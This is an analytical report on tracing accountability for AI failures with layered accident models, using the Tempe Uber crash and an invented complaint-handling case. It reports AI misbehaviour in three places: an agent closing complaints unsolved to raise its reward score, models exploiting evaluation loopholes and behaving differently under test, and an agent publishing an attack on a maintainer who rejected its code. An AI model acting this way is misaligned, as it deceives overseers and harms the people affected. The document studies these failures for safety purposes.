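# Locating accountability for AI failures with layered accident models

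## Accountability and the levels of the AI hierarchy

Layered accident models are methods for tracing an accident's causes upward, from the person or machine at the scene through managers and company boards to regulators and governments. Safety scientists developed them for hazardous industries such as aviation. The two best known are AcciMap, a diagram that places causes on levels and joins them with arrows, and HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts failures into a fixed list of categories. These methods seem well suited to artificial intelligence, because an AI model usually passes through several organisations before it is used, and each can blame another when it causes harm. This section considers who has to answer for that harm and whether a causal diagram can show it.

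### What it means to answer for something

Much of the literature on AI borrows its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration who was writing about the European Union. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a boss. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

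The word "may" matters because Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences, whether or not they follow, separates being held to account from handing over information when it suits. Besides fines, the consequences can include a minister losing office, or redress secured by an ombudsman who has no power to punish. Transparency alone is not enough for accountability, because publishing a document obliges no particular forum to scrutinise it. A lab that publishes a safety report is transparent, but it becomes accountable once somebody can ask follow-up questions and the answers can lead to consequences. Control also differs from accountability, since it includes orders given in advance.

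The actor has to be a human being or an institution, not the AI system itself. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) recasts the accountability relationship as a forum's ability to request information from an agent, discuss it and sanction the agent, and concludes that too much of today's AI allows none of these. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) rules out AI systems as actors more firmly, on the grounds that no legal system treats them as persons and that they are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise.

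An invented case shows how accountability differs from related concepts. A retailer uses an AI agent to handle customer complaints. One customer writes that a phone charger is getting hot. The agent marks the complaint as resolved without passing it on, and a month later the same model of charger starts a fire in someone's kitchen. An engineer at the lab that trained the agent chose to reward it for the number of complaints it closed. A manager at the retailer let it close complaints without approval. A clerk was supposed to check the closed complaints, but the agent closed two thousand a night.

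All three people contributed causally, because the fire would have been less likely if any of them had acted differently. For moral blame, Porter and colleagues also require that the person could have chosen otherwise, could have foreseen the outcome, and fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care. The clerk is probably not to blame, because nobody could check two thousand complaints a night. Legal liability has its own tests. In common-law negligence, the claimant must show a duty of care, a breach, harm that the breach caused, and harm of a kind the duty covers, so the retailer might well be liable even though nobody in it is very much to blame. The retailer is accountable for how it handles complaints if a product-safety regulator can summon it, demand an explanation and order a recall, even if the inquiry ends by clearing it.

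Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for either blame or liability. People nevertheless conflate the three. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver alone carried criminal liability. Porter and colleagues accept that she was negligent, but the engineering failures were also well documented, and prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit. Researchers call a person in her position a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human absorbs the blame for a wider failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

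### Who decides, who can see, and who answers to whom

The model and its tools are at the bottom of the AI hierarchy. The levels above them are, in ascending order, operating staff, technical management, company leadership, regulators and legislators. Two organisations usually share the company levels, each with its own staff, managers and leaders. The developer, or lab, trains the model. The deployer puts the system to use under its own authority. A deployer may be a bank or hospital, for example, or a lab that runs its own model.

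| Position | What it decides | What it can see | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual developer | Data, reward signals and code for one component | That component in detail, and little of how customers use it | A line manager |
| Research or product team | What to train for, which tests to run, which safeguards to ship | Test results and whatever usage logs the lab keeps | Lab leadership |
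| Lab leadership | Release dates, safety budgets, how much risk to accept | Summaries from the teams | The board, investors, regulators, courts |
| Deployer | The system's tasks and permissions, and who reviews its work | Its own setting and records, but not the training | Customers, sector regulators, courts |
| User | The goal, and whether to rely on the result | The output and the case at hand | An employer or professional body, if any |
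| Regulator | What to inspect and when to impose penalties | What firms must disclose and what it can audit | Ministers, the legislature, courts |
| Legislator | Who bears which duties, and what powers regulators have | Hearings, reports and incidents that become public | Voters |

The EU's AI Act calls the developer the "provider". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reserves "deployer" for a firm in the middle that adapts a model for a particular trade, and calls the business that runs it the "user". Its account of who knows what applies under either set of terms, and none of the three parties has all the relevant information. Developers understand their models' limitations and known failure modes, but not how others will use them. The firms that adapt models are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise the system for the settings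 where harm occurs. The business running the system understands its own use best, but may never hear of a weakness found earlier in the supply chain.

System prompts, the standing instructions an organisation places ahead of a user's request, are a small, concrete example. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in the chain can add its own prompt and can see only that one. If the model starts to treat a group of people unfairly, a deployer cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier one, or the combination.

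Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out a further difficulty for regulators in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies. Labs change models after release, and deployers change the data and prompts around them, so the system an inspector examines may not be the one running a week later. The review also matches each actor to the records a forum can use to question it. For a lab, these include the model card (a published description of the model) and evaluation reports; for the builder of an application, its logs; for the deploying organisation, its policies and audit trails; and for a professional who reviews the output, a signed record of the review. To find out whether the actors at a given level could have answered for their conduct, an investigator can start by checking whether these records exist.

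Chaturvedi and colleagues place the regulator outside this structure, as a forum that judges the others. Layered accident models instead include regulators and legislators in the hierarchy, because their decisions can also contribute to an accident. Bovens's account supports including them. In a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to officials. Representatives and ministers are therefore each a forum for those below them and an actor who answers to those above. A team manager in a lab also has both roles.

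Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton School, uses a coarser scheme with four levels: individuals, organisations, governments and global bodies. It usefully includes international institutions, but it puts labs and deployers on one level. This hides the boundary between them, where Reed and colleagues find that much of the knowledge gets lost.

When many people contribute to a failure, a forum has to decide whom to hold accountable. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways to handle it. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, as courts often do. It can call the person at the top to account, who then deals with subordinates internally. It can hold any member answerable for the whole organisation's conduct, which is quick but usually unfair. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution, as a medical tribunal does. A causal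 diagram helps most with the individual approach, and hardly at all when the forum has already decided to hold the chief executive accountable.

### Three ways accountability can break down

Any part of Bovens's accountability relationship can be missing, so there are three breakdowns to look for in any AI failure: no one has a duty to explain, whoever has the duty lacks the information or power to meet it, or no forum enforces it.

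When companies volunteer information about how they manage risk, it is easy to overlook that they may have no duty to do so. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how companies plan to manage the risks of more capable models. As of February 2026, a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of this risk management into law, but most of it was still voluntary, so companies could stop explaining themselves. Lower in the hierarchy, people may not know that any standard applies to them. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, read 15 papers and drew on 27 interviews with AI professionals. They found 20 passages in the interviews, but none in the papers, about practitioners being unaware of the relevant guidelines or having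 no contact with them.

The clerk in the charger case had a duty but no means of meeting it. Nguyen and colleagues call this nominal responsibility, meaning that the role exists on paper but carries no real authority to intervene. Reed and colleagues take from the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor the principle that an accountable party must have both knowledge and control, and they explain why that party often lacks the knowledge. A supplier may keep a risk confidential for commercial reasons, or may not realise that it has created one. Other risks come from the way two suppliers' components interact, and appear only once the system is in use. Policy can also assign responsibility from the start without ensuring knowledge or control. Chaturvedi and colleagues complain that calls for "human oversight" rarely specify which human should oversee the system, what evidence they should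 see, and what authority they have to overrule it.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the lack of a working forum with a real case. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent's operator remained unidentified for more than a week and OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability, so there was nobody to call on for an explanation.

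Nguyen and colleagues go further, concluding from such cases that some arrangements of actors, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable however hard anyone tries. This claim is stronger than their evidence supports. They used three public sources to apply a 20-question checklist to OpenClaw and found 17 of the 20 conditions present. Without a contrasting case, it is hard to know whether any arrangement would score low. They also allow that accountability can become possible if the arrangement changes. That concession is useful because the three breakdowns call for different changes. A legislator can create a missing duty. A clerk with too many complaints needs a smaller caseload and the power to reopen a complaint. Where no forum exists, the remedy is an institution with the authority to identify and penalise the operator.

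### Active failures, latent conditions and Swiss cheese

The vocabulary for describing how weaknesses at different levels combine comes largely from the psychologist James Reason. Writing about hospitals in *Human error*, Reason (2000) contrasted two approaches to error. The person approach is to blame whoever is at the sharp end, where the last action before the harm occurs. The system approach is to assume that people will err and ask why the defences failed. He observed that blaming individuals is emotionally satisfying and convenient for managers, but it is often wrong. He cites a finding from aviation maintenance that some 90% of quality lapses were blameless.

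Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, procedures and alert staff are each a slice, with holes that open, close and move. One hole seldom matters, but an accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

Two things make the holes. Active failures are errors and violations at the sharp end, such as the Chernobyl operators' decision to switch off successive safety systems. Latent conditions are older weaknesses that designers, procedure writers and senior managers leave behind, sometimes through decisions that were perfectly reasonable. They can provoke errors, as understaffing does, or leave a lasting gap, as an unreliable alarm does, and they may lie dormant for years. Because they exist before the accident, an organisation can find and fix them in advance. In the charger case the active failure is the closing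 of the complaint. The reward for closures, the missing approval step and the clerk's impossible workload are latent conditions. (Reason had people in mind at the sharp end. Putting an AI agent there is already an extension of his model.)

The Swiss cheese picture became so popular that one safety expert recalled six conference speakers in a row showing it. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that the metaphor draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. Holes lining up by chance are different from a capable agent that keeps trying until it finds a way through.

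Reason still saw a place for blame. He argued for a "just culture", in which people agree on where blameless conduct ends and blameworthy conduct begins, because without the trust this creates they will not report their mistakes. The Swiss cheese diagram does not show where that boundary lies.

### Misalignment

The agent in the charger case was doing what its training had encouraged, since training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The engineer wanted problems solved but rewarded closed complaints, which are easier to count, and the quickest way to close a complaint is to mark it closed without solving the problem. This is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. An incident is a misalignment-driven failure when such behaviour contributes to it and the cause is more than malfunction, misuse or operator error.

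Agents can easily be misaligned because they choose how to achieve the goals users give them. Reed and colleagues call this solution autonomy, as distinct from goal autonomy, which stays with the human user. Neither the retailer's manager nor the engineer chose to ignore the hot charger. Worse, the agent's shortcut raised the closure rate, which both of them were watching, so it looked like success.

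Testing before release will sometimes catch such problems, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A research team's view of its own model is therefore less reliable than the team's position suggests, even if it looks like the best view in the hierarchy.

### What counts as an incident

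The OECD's definition of an AI incident is widely used. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) counts an event or series of events as an incident if harm results, directly or indirectly, from the way people develop or use one or more AI systems, or from a malfunction. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps the same definition.

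It suits AI agents because it covers misuse, harm that arises when several AI systems interact, and harm during development. It also covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, such as the charger fire.

If the customer had smelled burning and pulled the plug in time, the OECD would class the event as a hazard, its term for events that could plausibly have led to harm, including near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that the AI Incident Database, a public archive, instead counts near harms as incidents, while legislators in the EU and California have set narrower triggers for mandatory reports. The difference affects accountability because a near miss leaves no injured person to complain or sue, so a forum may never hear of it unless somebody has a duty to report it. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports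 of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

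## Rasmussen's framework: accidents come from decisions at every level

In the Swiss cheese picture, an accident happens when holes in several defences line up by chance. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, attributed the alignment to decisions at every level, from the shop floor to the legislature. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he argued that people make sensible decisions under pressure to save money and effort, and that together these decisions prepare an accident that one ordinary slip can set off.

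His group reached this view by working up the hierarchy. They began by designing control systems for hazardous plants. They learned from accident records that they also had to understand the operators, then the people who planned the operators' work, then the managers, and finally the law that shaped managers' incentives. This gave them a useful model of each level but not of the whole system. Fixing one level often failed because people elsewhere adapted to the change in ways nobody had predicted.

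### Rules flow down and information flows up

Rasmussen treated safety as a control problem. His hierarchy has a hazardous process at the bottom, such as a chemical reaction or a ship at sea, and everyone above it helps keep it within safe limits. Legislators pass laws. Regulators and industry associations turn the laws into rules, companies turn the rules into policy, managers turn the policy into plans, and staff act on the plans. People at each level have to add detail, because those above them cannot know the local conditions.

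Information also has to travel back up the levels. Staff observe the process and keep logs, managers review operations, companies report incidents, and regulators analyse accidents and inform the government. Without this information, the people giving instructions cannot tell whether the instructions work. Rasmussen wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." The retailer with the overheating charger had a poor measuring channel because its manager could see how many complaints the agent closed, but not what was in them.

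Rasmussen wanted analysts to find out what each decision-maker was trying to achieve, what they knew about the actual situation, whether they were competent to control it, and whether they gave safety enough priority. A forum holding someone to account would ask similar questions, but Rasmussen meant his as a guide to redesigning the system.

The levels also change at different speeds. Technology changes fastest, management more slowly and law slowest. Rasmussen reported that regulators typically needed six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules, which was one reason American law had come to rely more on general duties, such as an employer's duty to keep a workplace free of recognised hazards. Under a general duty, the company works out the details itself. It has the knowledge to do so, but the regulator then depends heavily on what the company reports.

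Shipping shows how the flow of information up to legislators and guidance down to captains can fail. Drawing on investigations of tanker and ferry accidents, Rasmussen described a depressed market in the 1980s in which competition had neutralised both insurers and national administrations. Shipowners influenced the classification societies, the private bodies that certify ships. Owners and classification societies did not keep legislators properly informed, and captains received inadequate guidance.

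### Drift towards the boundary

Rasmussen pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: financial failure, unbearable workload and unsafe work. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from financial failure, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from unbearable workload. Both pressures move work towards the safety boundary. People also experiment constantly, so he compared their path to the random motion of gas molecules, combined with a steady drift.

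People rarely notice that they are approaching the safety boundary. A hazardous plant has several defences, so skipping one usually has no visible effect. Whether one person can safely skip a check depends on whether somebody in another department has already skipped theirs. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram of the causes includes the ship's design, equipment that the shipyard added, overloaded trucks, excess passengers, the design of the berths, time pressure from managers and the crew's working patterns. Each decision-maker was trying to run one part of the business cheaply, and none could see all the parts.

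This account also explains why blame tends to fall on the people working closest to the accident. Rasmussen observed that nobody follows rules to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike by doing so. After an accident, it is therefore easy to find someone near the scene who broke a formal rule by following established practice, and that person is likely to be punished. He was not surprised that accident reviews named human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80% of cases.

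Rasmussen argued that removing the "root cause" of an accident would probably only have postponed it, because another ordinary variation in somebody's work would have set it off later. Extra safety margins do not necessarily help, since people adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns counter the drift only while they last. He preferred to make the boundary visible to the people working near it and to let them practise coping there.

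The argument is persuasive, but the evidence for it is weaker. Rasmussen cited court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, and in all of them he found organisations migrating towards an accident under pressure to be cost-effective in a competitive environment. Chernobyl, a Soviet state reactor, had no competitors, though it did operate under pressure to produce. Because all four cases ended in disaster, they cannot show how many organisations faced the same pressures and stayed safe. This drift is therefore better treated as a hypothesis to check in each case than as a law.

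### How to draw an AcciMap

An AcciMap applies this framework to a single accident. *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) demonstrates the method on an accident in which a truck slid into a ditch on a snowy road, its tank ruptured, and oil ran into a stream that supplied a town's drinking water. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the critical event, the moment at which people lose control of the hazard. Here it is the rupture of the tank.
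2. Draw the physical events before and after it, including what people at the scene did. These go on the fifth level, "physical processes and actor activities". The sixth and lowest level, "equipment and surroundings", holds the setting, such as a boulder at the roadside.
3. Look upward for decisions that shaped those events. The fourth level is technical and operational management, which includes the scheduling of the transport. The third is company management and local government, the second is regulators and associations, and the first is national government.
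4. Draw arrows from each decision to its consequences, and number the boxes so that a reader can check them against the accident report. Where the analyst stops tracing a cause, a special symbol marks it as a precondition that the analysis takes no further.
5. Look for decision-makers who could have changed the course of events by deciding differently, and derive recommendations from those points. Rasmussen and Svedung warned that changes based on a single accident are likely to be ad hoc, so they combined several maps into a generic one for the whole industry.

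The levels correspond closely to those of the AI hierarchy, from the model and its tools up to legislators. But Rasmussen and Svedung wrote that AcciMap is aimed at designing better systems, "not at allocation of responsibility". They judged a map by whether it identifies the factors most open to improvement, not by whether it represents the facts truthfully. A court or parliamentary inquiry could hardly accept that standard. Anyone who uses an AcciMap to work out who should answer for an accident needs a stricter rule for what goes into it, and at a minimum should be able to trace every box to evidence.

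### A worked example: the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, some distance from the nearest crosswalk. An experimental driving system was steering a Volvo SUV toward her at 45 miles an hour. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the system and was testing it on public roads, so Uber was both developer and deployer. One employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed.

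The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never correctly predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reported that the software did not account for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. According to *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the system restarted its tracking with each new classification, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's path.

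With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent and that the braking it was allowed to use could not prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency just to soften an impact, and relied on the operator instead. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour and killed her.

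In the table below, the third column does the work of an AcciMap's arrows.

| Level | Contributing factor | What it led to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Government | The federal government had set no safety standards for automated driving systems | Each state had to decide what to require | NTSB |
| 1. Government | Arizona's governor encouraged Uber to test there after California revoked its vehicle registrations in a dispute over permits | Uber tested in a state that asked for less | Stanton and colleagues |
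| 2. Regulators | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration left safety self-assessments voluntary and had no adequate process for evaluating them | No federal check on Uber's plans | NTSB |
| 2. Regulators | Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests | No state check either | NTSB |
| 3. Company and local government | Uber's unit had a poor safety culture, with no formal safety plan or separate safety division | Weak risk assessment and supervision | NTSB; Fortune |
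| 3. Company and local government | Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one | One person had to do all the monitoring | NTSB |
| 3. Company and local government | The brick paving on the city's central reservation looked like a path | The paving may have invited people to cross there | NTSB |
| 4. Technical management | Uber switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them | The car lost a backup | NTSB |
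| 4. Technical management | Uber ruled out emergency braking once a crash was unavoidable | The car did not brake hard to soften the impact | NTSB |
| 4. Technical management | Uber could review video of its operators but rarely did | Inattention could go unnoticed | NTSB |
| 5. People at the scene | The operator watched her phone | She reacted too late | NTSB |
| 5. People at the scene | Herzberg, impaired by drugs, crossed away from a crosswalk | She entered the car's path | NTSB |
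| 6. Equipment and surroundings | The software did not recognise a pedestrian or predict her path | The car did not brake in time | NTSB |

Two of the sources in the table are secondary. Fortune (2019) reported the missing safety plan and safety division. It also reported that Uber had removed the second operator less than five months before the crash. The detail about the governor comes from *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019), which includes a much larger AcciMap of the crash, with 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events.

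The bottom two levels of the table were hard to fill in. AcciMap separates what people do from the equipment they use, and software that drives a car fits both categories. The table treats the software as equipment, which fits the AI hierarchy, but this makes the misclassification look like a condition of the scene, like the paving, when it was part of the driving.

A single box can also conceal a dispute that matters a great deal for accountability. Streetsblog USA reported that Uber said it disabled Volvo's automatic braking because Volvo had designed it for a human driver and Uber's system could not at that time be built on top of it. Stanton and colleagues instead wrote that Uber's engineers disabled it because false alarms could make the ride erratic. The box and its arrow are the same whether the engineers faced a technical constraint, as in the first account, or gave up some safety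 for a smoother ride, as in the second.

Stanton and colleagues tested eight accident-analysis methods for a possible British road-collision investigation body and recommended AcciMap. Only AcciMap and STAMP-CAST, a method based on control and feedback, covered all six levels. AcciMap also met six of seven principles of accident causation. This result is less impressive because AcciMap came from Rasmussen and, as the researchers acknowledged, so did the principles. They also based their practicality scores on their own expertise and experience with the methods.

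Their map led to 21 recommendations across eight levels, the usual six plus national committees and international influences. They wanted states to require permits for road tests, companies to put two drivers in each car and leave its built-in safety systems on, and city planners to fence off central reservations where people were likely to cross. Because they worked from the NTSB's short preliminary report and news coverage, they got some details wrong. They suggested that Herzberg might have missed the warning signs because the road had no lighting, but according to the final report the road was lit, with five of the six nearby street lights working.

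### One person punished

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. But all six of its recommendations went to organisations: two to the federal highway safety agency, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

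The criminal case, by contrast, concerned only one of the thirteen factors in the table. In November 2019, twenty months after the crash, prosecutors had still not decided whether to charge the operator, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). They eventually charged her with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber's self-driving unit.

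She deserved some of the blame. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Her position therefore differed from that of the clerk in the charger case, whose task was impossible. But the NTSB also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber was negligent too, because it should have expected some operators to lapse and had removed the colleague who might have noticed.

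The reasons nobody else had to answer differ by level. The federal self-assessment was voluntary, so Uber had no duty to explain its safety plans to the highway agency. Arizona had no process through which an official could have asked for them. Uber's managers had the authority and the video they needed to supervise operators properly, but no outside body made them do it before somebody died. An AcciMap shows all these people, but the analyst has to find information about their duties and powers elsewhere.

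Some safety researchers think this kind of analysis gives too much attention to the upper levels. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024), another study of Tempe based on Rasmussen's framework, cites Reason among those who want more balance between management failures and front-line errors. Appicharla disagrees and counts this reluctance to examine the upper levels among the hidden causes of accidents. The Tempe evidence supports a middle position. Decisions at the upper levels explain why the car had so few defences, but the operator's phone use also contributed to the crash.

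### Hazards that people already knew about

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this way of thinking to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They argue that closer examination of disasters reveals hazards that were well known beforehand, which organisations failed to act on for social, political and economic reasons. They therefore reject the idea that disasters are unforeseeable freak events.

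Kroll and colleagues draw examples from many industries. Engineers repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather, but pressure at NASA and its contractor overrode the warnings. About two and a half years before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, its risk department ran a stress test showing that rising interest rates could hurt its bonds, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. They see the same habits in AI companies, including safety reviews that cannot stop a release, research on harms that has to pass through the legal and public relations departments, and good benchmark scores treated as proof of safety. They also cite the Uber case as an example of organisations pushing responsibility down to a human operator who is a poor backup for automation.

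Tempe supports their main claim only in part. The NTSB wrote that Uber did not adequately manage the "anticipated" risk of its system's limitations, so the company expected the software to fail in some situations. The problem was also fixable. Fortune reported that, according to Uber, its revised software would have identified Herzberg and triggered braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised the problem of complacency, which researchers had described decades earlier. Another of Kroll and colleagues' own cases fits even less well. The developers of an algorithm that allocated extra healthcare were explicitly worried about racial bias. They used past spending as a measure of illness and did not see that this would introduce bias, because Black patients in the US spend far less on care for equivalent conditions.

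An investigator who says a hazard was "known beforehand" therefore needs to say who knew. An engineer who knew of a hazard and kept quiet has to explain why, and so does a manager who heard the warning and carried on. A manager who never heard it may have a good defense, unless finding out was part of the job. Tracing Rasmussen's upward flow of information helps an investigator find where a warning stopped.

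Kroll and colleagues also refuse, more contentiously, to treat AI as "a disaster in itself". They set aside dangers from inventions that do not yet exist, especially where these worries distract from how harm arises in real systems of people, organisations and machines. They regard alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developers intend, as a property of one component. A system can still be unsafe when that component meets its specification.

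They are right that a model does harm only through the access, permissions and supervision that people give it. In the charger case, an approval step would have prevented the fire even if the agent had been just as inclined to close complaints. But Rasmussen's method suggests that the model is still an important place to look for danger. He insisted that an analyst begin with the particular hazard at the bottom of the hierarchy and what it takes to control it, because a ferry and a nuclear reactor need different controls. An AI system that pursues aims nobody intended presumably needs different controls from one that merely makes mistakes.

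Rasmussen also took seriously disasters that had not yet happened. He thought safety managers could learn from statistics on frequent, small accidents and from investigations of occasional larger ones, such as plane crashes. For rare and unacceptable accidents, such as a nuclear meltdown, he thought engineers could not wait for experience and had to rely on predictive models of how an accident would unfold. Anyone who thinks advanced AI belongs in this last group has good grounds within safety science for studying AI disasters before they happen. But they also need a credible model of the accident, which is much harder to produce for AI than for a reactor because engineers understand the reactor's physics.

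### What an AcciMap leaves out

Some criticism of AcciMap comes from researchers who had recommended it. In *Complexity theory in accident causation*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) used it to look for 15 "systems thinking tenets" in 11 catastrophes. The tenets describe conditions and characteristics of work systems that safety researchers believe contribute to accidents. The team concluded that the tenets could play a part in causing accidents, but the exercise also led them to question what AcciMap could capture. Three of the five researchers had endorsed it for road crashes two years earlier.

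In that earlier comparison, the only principle AcciMap missed was the migration from safe to unsafe performance, which is the central idea of the framework it came from. An AcciMap does not show change over time. The Tempe table records that Uber switched off Volvo's braking, removed an operator and seldom reviewed its videos, but it does not show in what order these things happened, or whether each made the next more dangerous without anybody noticing. It also does not establish the pressure behind them. Stanton and colleagues describe strong competition to put the first fully autonomous car on the road, which makes such a migration plausible, but if Uber's explanation about Volvo's brakes is correct, Uber removed at least one of the defences for a technical reason.

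Stanton and colleagues suggest adding causal loop diagrams, which show how changes in a system reinforce or counteract one another over time. A simpler improvement would be to date every factor and record who knew about it then. This would especially help with accountability, because a forum should judge a decision by the information available at the time. Appicharla warns that analysts who know the outcome tend to overestimate what the people involved could have foreseen, and an undated diagram makes that mistake easier.

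Hulme and colleagues' doubts are a stronger objection to using AcciMap as a complete account of an accident than to using it to find the people an inquiry should question. For finding those people, its most serious weakness is that it has no built-in list of the kinds of failure to look for. This makes it flexible, but two analysts might draw different maps of the same accident. The lack of a list also makes maps of different accidents hard to combine, so an investigator with fifty AI incidents could not easily tell whether the same failure kept recurring.

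## HFACS: tracing an unsafe act back to the organisation

HFACS has the fixed list of failures that AcciMap lacks. An investigator starts with the unsafe act on the front line, works up through three more levels, and chooses from set categories at each one. Scott Shappell of the US Federal Aviation Administration and Douglas Wiegmann of the University of Illinois based the first version on more than 300 US naval aviation accidents. They refined it with data from the Army, the Air Force and civilian agencies.

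Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) wanted to make Reason's Swiss cheese model usable. In *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, they called it "simply a theory with few details on how to apply it", because Reason had never defined the holes in terms of everyday operations. Without such definitions, investigators will struggle to find the holes before or after an accident.

### Why users want fixed categories

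When part of an aircraft breaks, engineers examine the wreckage and record their findings in a well-organised database to see if the same part keeps failing. Records of human error used to be much vaguer. Accidents due to mechanical failure alone had fallen sharply over 40 years, while those involving human error had fallen much more slowly, and *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann and Shappell, 2001) linked this difference to the quality of the records. Without good data, airlines and agencies chose safety programmes by intuition or fashion and could not tell which ones worked.

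Their study shows how fixed categories can reveal trends that are hard to spot when reading reports one at a time. Two coders sorted the 319 human causes recorded for 119 US commercial accidents from 1990 to 1996 in which the crew had played a part. Every cause fitted a category. About 60% of the accidents involved at least one skill-based error, a slip in a well-practised task. The share involving a rule violation rose from 6% in 1990 to 46% in 1996.

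Only 16% of the accidents had any supervisory or organisational cause on record. Wiegmann and Shappell suggested that such causes may matter less in commercial aviation than Reason's model implies, or that investigators may rarely identify them. Their data could not show which explanation was right, because the coders used only causes that investigators had already found. A regulator counting causes in AI labs' incident reports would have the same difficulty, since a low count of organisational causes could mean that the labs are well run or that nobody looked for such causes.

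A fixed list of categories can at least prompt investigators to look for causes they might otherwise miss. In 1982 an airliner crashed into the Potomac River in Washington after its captain repeatedly dismissed the first officer's concern about the engine readings. Shappell and Wiegmann suggested that pairing a dominant captain with a weak junior colleague had probably contributed, although the accident report did not specifically address the pairing. They list poor crew pairing as an example of unsafe supervision, so an investigator using HFACS has a reason to ask who assigned the crew.

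### The four levels

The table lists the 17 categories in the 2000 version of HFACS, from those closest to the accident up to those at the organisational level. The examples are invented and replace the pilot with a lab employee.

| Level | Category | Example at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based error | An engineer deletes the wrong file during a routine clean-up |
| Unsafe acts | Decision error | An engineer mistakes a real warning in the test results for random noise |
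| Unsafe acts | Perceptual error | An engineer misreads a cluttered chart and thinks a falling score is rising |
| Unsafe acts | Routine violation | Engineers approve each other's code unread, and managers tolerate it |
| Unsafe acts | Exceptional violation | One engineer, against the rules and out of character, copies a model to a personal laptop |
| Preconditions | Adverse mental state | After several smooth launches, an overconfident tester skims the results |
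| Preconditions | Adverse physiological state | An engineer with flu handles an emergency |
| Preconditions | Physical or mental limitation | A reviewer has an hour to read a thousand transcripts |
| Preconditions | Crew resource mismanagement | The training team does not tell the testers that it has changed a reward signal |
| Preconditions | Personal readiness | An engineer stays up all night before a shift |
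| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision | A manager gives new testers no training |
| Unsafe supervision | Planned inappropriate operations | A manager schedules a launch for a week when the experienced testers are away |
| Unsafe supervision | Failure to correct a known problem | A manager knows that a monitoring tool misses alerts and leaves it in use |
| Unsafe supervision | Supervisory violation | A manager waives a safety review that company rules require |
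| Organisational influences | Resource management | Leadership cuts the testing budget |
| Organisational influences | Organisational climate | Staff believe that anyone who delays a launch will miss promotion |
| Organisational influences | Operational process | The launch procedure has no test for a known kind of misbehaviour |

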